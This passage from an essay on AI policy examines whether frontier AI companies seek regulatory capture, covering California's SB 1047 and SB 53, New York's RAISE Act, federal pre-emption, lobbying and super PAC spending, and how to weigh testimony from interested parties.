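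The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) nevertheless told Wiener that the bill's requirement for certification under penalty of perjury would handicap start-ups "to the benefit of big tech", which has large legal teams. In the same letter, the firm reported widespread concern from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem", so the companies it expected to benefit apparently did not see the bill as an advantage.

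House Science Committee Democrats (2024) raised a better objection, that a law covering only a few large companies gives them an unusual chance to influence their regulator, since nobody else has much reason to follow its work. Covering more companies would answer this objection but revive the complaint about small developers.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had registered lobbyists working on the bill. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, every major AI company, including Anthropic, either lobbied against it directly or belonged to a trade group that did. The industry's lobbying may not have decided the outcome, because Nancy Pelosi, several other Democrats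 in Congress and many open-source developers had also urged changes or a veto.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and pre-emption

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which kept the published safety frameworks but dropped the audits, the liability and the shutdown requirement. It also changed the reporting deadline to the 15 days Anthropic had requested the year before. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom suggesting that California treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or agreed to work with the federal testing centre. After the law passed, Meta called it a step in the right direction. Meta had just set up a California political committee to support candidates who favour light AI regulation.

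New York's RAISE Act took a similar course. In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised an early version, saying its fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Hochul negotiated softer terms and signed the act that December. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it and repeated that they preferred a national standard.

The companies divided more sharply over pre-emption. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the White House to support federal rules that would override state laws on frontier models. That spring the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep it. Dario Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that the ban was too blunt, and Microsoft's own chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, warned publicly against such bans. The Senate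 voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Overriding state laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable once amended | Endorsed | Opposed the ten-year ban |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | No endorsement | Asked for pre-emption |
| Meta | Opposed | Accepted it after signing | Reportedly lobbied for the ban |
| Microsoft | Opposed | No endorsement | Reportedly lobbied for the ban |
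| OpenAI | Opposed | Suggested accepting EU or federal compliance | Asked for pre-emption |

The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no federal law to replace them, is a very clear example of capture by weak rules, although it failed. But pre-emption can also make rules stricter, as it would if a national law requiring independent testing replaced SB 53. It is therefore hard to judge a company's support for pre-emption until the company says what should replace the state laws.

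Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, compares the plans that Amodei of Anthropic, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Altman of OpenAI had published by the summer of 2026, all within five weeks. All three wanted independent tests before release and a single body that could restrict access to dangerous models. They also preferred American leadership to differing state rules or rival national ones.

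In 2026, leading developers were asking for rules that could stop a competitor's product, so the theory of capture by strict rules fits that year much better than 2024. But the dangers had also become much easier to demonstrate by then, and a sincere developer might have changed its mind in the same year. Anthropic had told Newsom in August 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years". Announcing the change in advance counts in the company's favour, though by 2026 it also had a leading position to protect.

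Anthropic's support for limits on selling advanced chips to China fits the strict-rules theory more closely. The limits slow Chinese developers, some of whom give away models that compete with Anthropic's. In his Washington Examiner piece, Eric Miller lists the limits as the third part of Amodei's plan and argues that they have backfired by pushing China to build its own chip industry. Amodei defends the limits on national security grounds, and readers who accept his argument will see a good policy that happens to help Anthropic.

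### Lobbying and election spending

Wei and colleagues cite a 120 percent rise in the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States between 2022 and 2023, with industry employing 85 percent of them. The newer developers still spend relatively little on lobbying. In 2024, Meta reported $24.4 million of federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million. OpenAI and Anthropic had each reached about $3 million by 2025. These totals cover all of each company's lobbying, which for Meta includes children's safety on social media.

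Elections attract far more money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports over $180 million in donations ahead of the 2026 midterms from donors including OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and to groups that don't have to name their donors. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, argues that such sums drown out the public.

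But these donors were partly paying to defeat each other. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025 with money from Brockman and OpenAI's investors, works to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Public First started a few months later to counter it, and says it favours tighter regulation. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that Amodei had given that sum to Public First's side.

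Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money isn't used in elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, links to a Reuters report of a $20 million gift in July. The condition may matter less than it seems, because if the nonprofit can pay for its staff and issue campaigns with Anthropic's money, it can ask other donors to fund its election work.

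The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42 percent) on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in Manhattan and lost to Micah Lasher in June. The money may have contributed, but Lasher also had the support of the retiring incumbent, Jerrold Nadler. Bores told Sledge that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

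After that the networks became more careful. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, while its network still reported $34 million in cash. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), it had also passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

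If OpenAI's backers wanted strict rules that would shut out competitors, they should have supported Bores. His law puts its heaviest duties on large developers, but it also requires much of what OpenAI already did. Instead, a network funded by OpenAI's president and investors tried to end his career. Public First's money is consistent with an attempt to capture regulation through strict rules, but also with simple agreement about the risks.

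### David Sacks and Anthropic

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of capture on 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. In a reply to a post by Clark on X, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

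Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei published a longer reply, in which he aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance's views on AI. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) covers the reply and a defence of the company by Hoffman, an investor who sits on Microsoft's board. Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its main duties, and said it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups because they are among its most important customers.

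Amodei's point about customers is sound, but it applies only to start-ups that build on Claude and so bring Anthropic money. The exemption also covers start-ups that train competing models, which take money away from Anthropic.

Sacks's claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for the states' AI legislation is weak. Legislators in all fifty states introduced AI bills in 2025, many of them about deepfakes, chatbots or hiring, and advocacy groups had sponsored SB 1047 before Anthropic was willing to support it. He was right that Anthropic had helped SB 53 pass and that its warnings about danger might serve its interests. But to establish regulatory capture, he would also have to show that SB 53 harms the public, and the law mostly requires a handful of very large companies to publish what they are doing.

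### What the accusers stand to gain

Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised the president under ethics waivers that let him keep some financial interests. Most others who accuse the leading developers of regulatory capture also have something to gain.

When Meta fought SB 1047, it was giving away its Llama models, which people had downloaded more than 300 million times. Meta makes its money from advertising, so free models cost it little revenue and put pressure on companies that sell access to theirs. IBM, which opposed the bill outright, sells software and consulting to businesses that want alternatives to OpenAI. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM launched, warned that SB 1047 would "increase reliance on proprietary systems", which would mean more sales for its members' competitors. Nvidia sells more chips when more people can run models, and it loses sales from the export controls that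 Amodei supports.

Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that it held investments in nearly 100 AI companies. It presented itself as a defender of small companies when it campaigned against SB 1047, but Transformer points out that it also owned part of OpenAI, as did Y Combinator. The firm's claim that early-stage start-ups "routinely" spend more than $100 million on training is also somewhat doubtful. Its evidence was that many start-ups had *raised* more than $100 million, but the bill's threshold applied to the cost of a single model. A few months later, the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 cost far less than that threshold.

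Open-source groups had smaller stakes and made more moderate requests. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they shared the aim of responsible AI and wanted changes to keep the bill from harming open-source developers. Hugging Face earns money from hosting open models, and EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that trains them. Mozilla gets most of its revenue from Google, one of the Forum's founders, so a critic could accuse it of bias in either direction.

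Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese models later overtook American ones in downloads anyway. Stoica may have been right about the competition, but the bill can't have caused the change.

### When an interest should count

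These financial interests don't make anyone's reasons for a rule better or worse. Meta's claim that it can't recall published weights serves its interests, but it is also true. Anthropic benefits from its warnings about AI and hacking, and its model did find thousands of severe software flaws.

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm helped sponsor SB 1047. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and might have profited from the bill's audits. When critics objected in 2024, he gave up his stake in the company, which did not change the merits of the bill.

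People's interests matter more when others have to take their word for something. If a company says that a test is too expensive or that its model is safe, outsiders often can't check, so they have to ask how likely the company would be to say this if it were false.

A company's position on a policy is stronger evidence when it goes against the company's interest, which happens less often. Suppose a legislator thinks an export control is equally likely to be harmful or useful. A chip maker would oppose a harmful control 95 percent of the time and a useful one 90 percent of the time, because either would reduce its sales. If the company opposes the control, the legislator should become only 51 percent confident that it is harmful. If the company supports it, the legislator should become 67 percent confident that it is useful.

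Anthropic told Newsom in its letter that the compliance burden of SB 1047 was feasible "for companies like ours". This is fairly reliable evidence about Anthropic, which knew its own costs and would have been hurt by exaggerating how easy the bill was, but it isn't evidence about a company with 30 employees. Meta knew better than almost anyone whether it would release fewer open models under the bill, but it had a strong incentive to say it would, whether or not that was true.

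A change of position deserves a closer look if the speaker's interests changed at the same time. Altman turned against prior approval between 2023 and 2025, while OpenAI's business grew much larger and so had more to lose if a regulator interrupted it. He may have learned something in that time, but anyone relying on his judgement rather than his reasons should want to know what he learned.

### A divided bloc

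Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, see the campaign spending as a reflection of political divisions within the industry. One of these divisions is among the Forum's own members. Anthropic endorsed a state law while other members asked Washington to override such laws, and in Manhattan, money from people at two of the Forum's founding companies paid for opposing campaigns. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that six companies share a single plan to write the rules.

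The companies agree more than the election campaigns suggest. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and Anthropic came to mildly favour it, but both objected to giving a new California agency power over frontier models. Both also prefer national rules to state ones. A smaller bloc may be enough to capture regulation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders converged in the summer of 2026, are the same three companies that edited the White House framework and are planning the Standards Authority.

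Disagreement between companies doesn't guarantee that anyone represents the public. A candidate in a primary might face one AI-funded group that wants almost no rules for frontier models and another that wants moderately strict ones. Neither group is known for campaigning for illustrators whose work is in the training data, and those illustrators are unlikely to have $20 million to start a group of their own.
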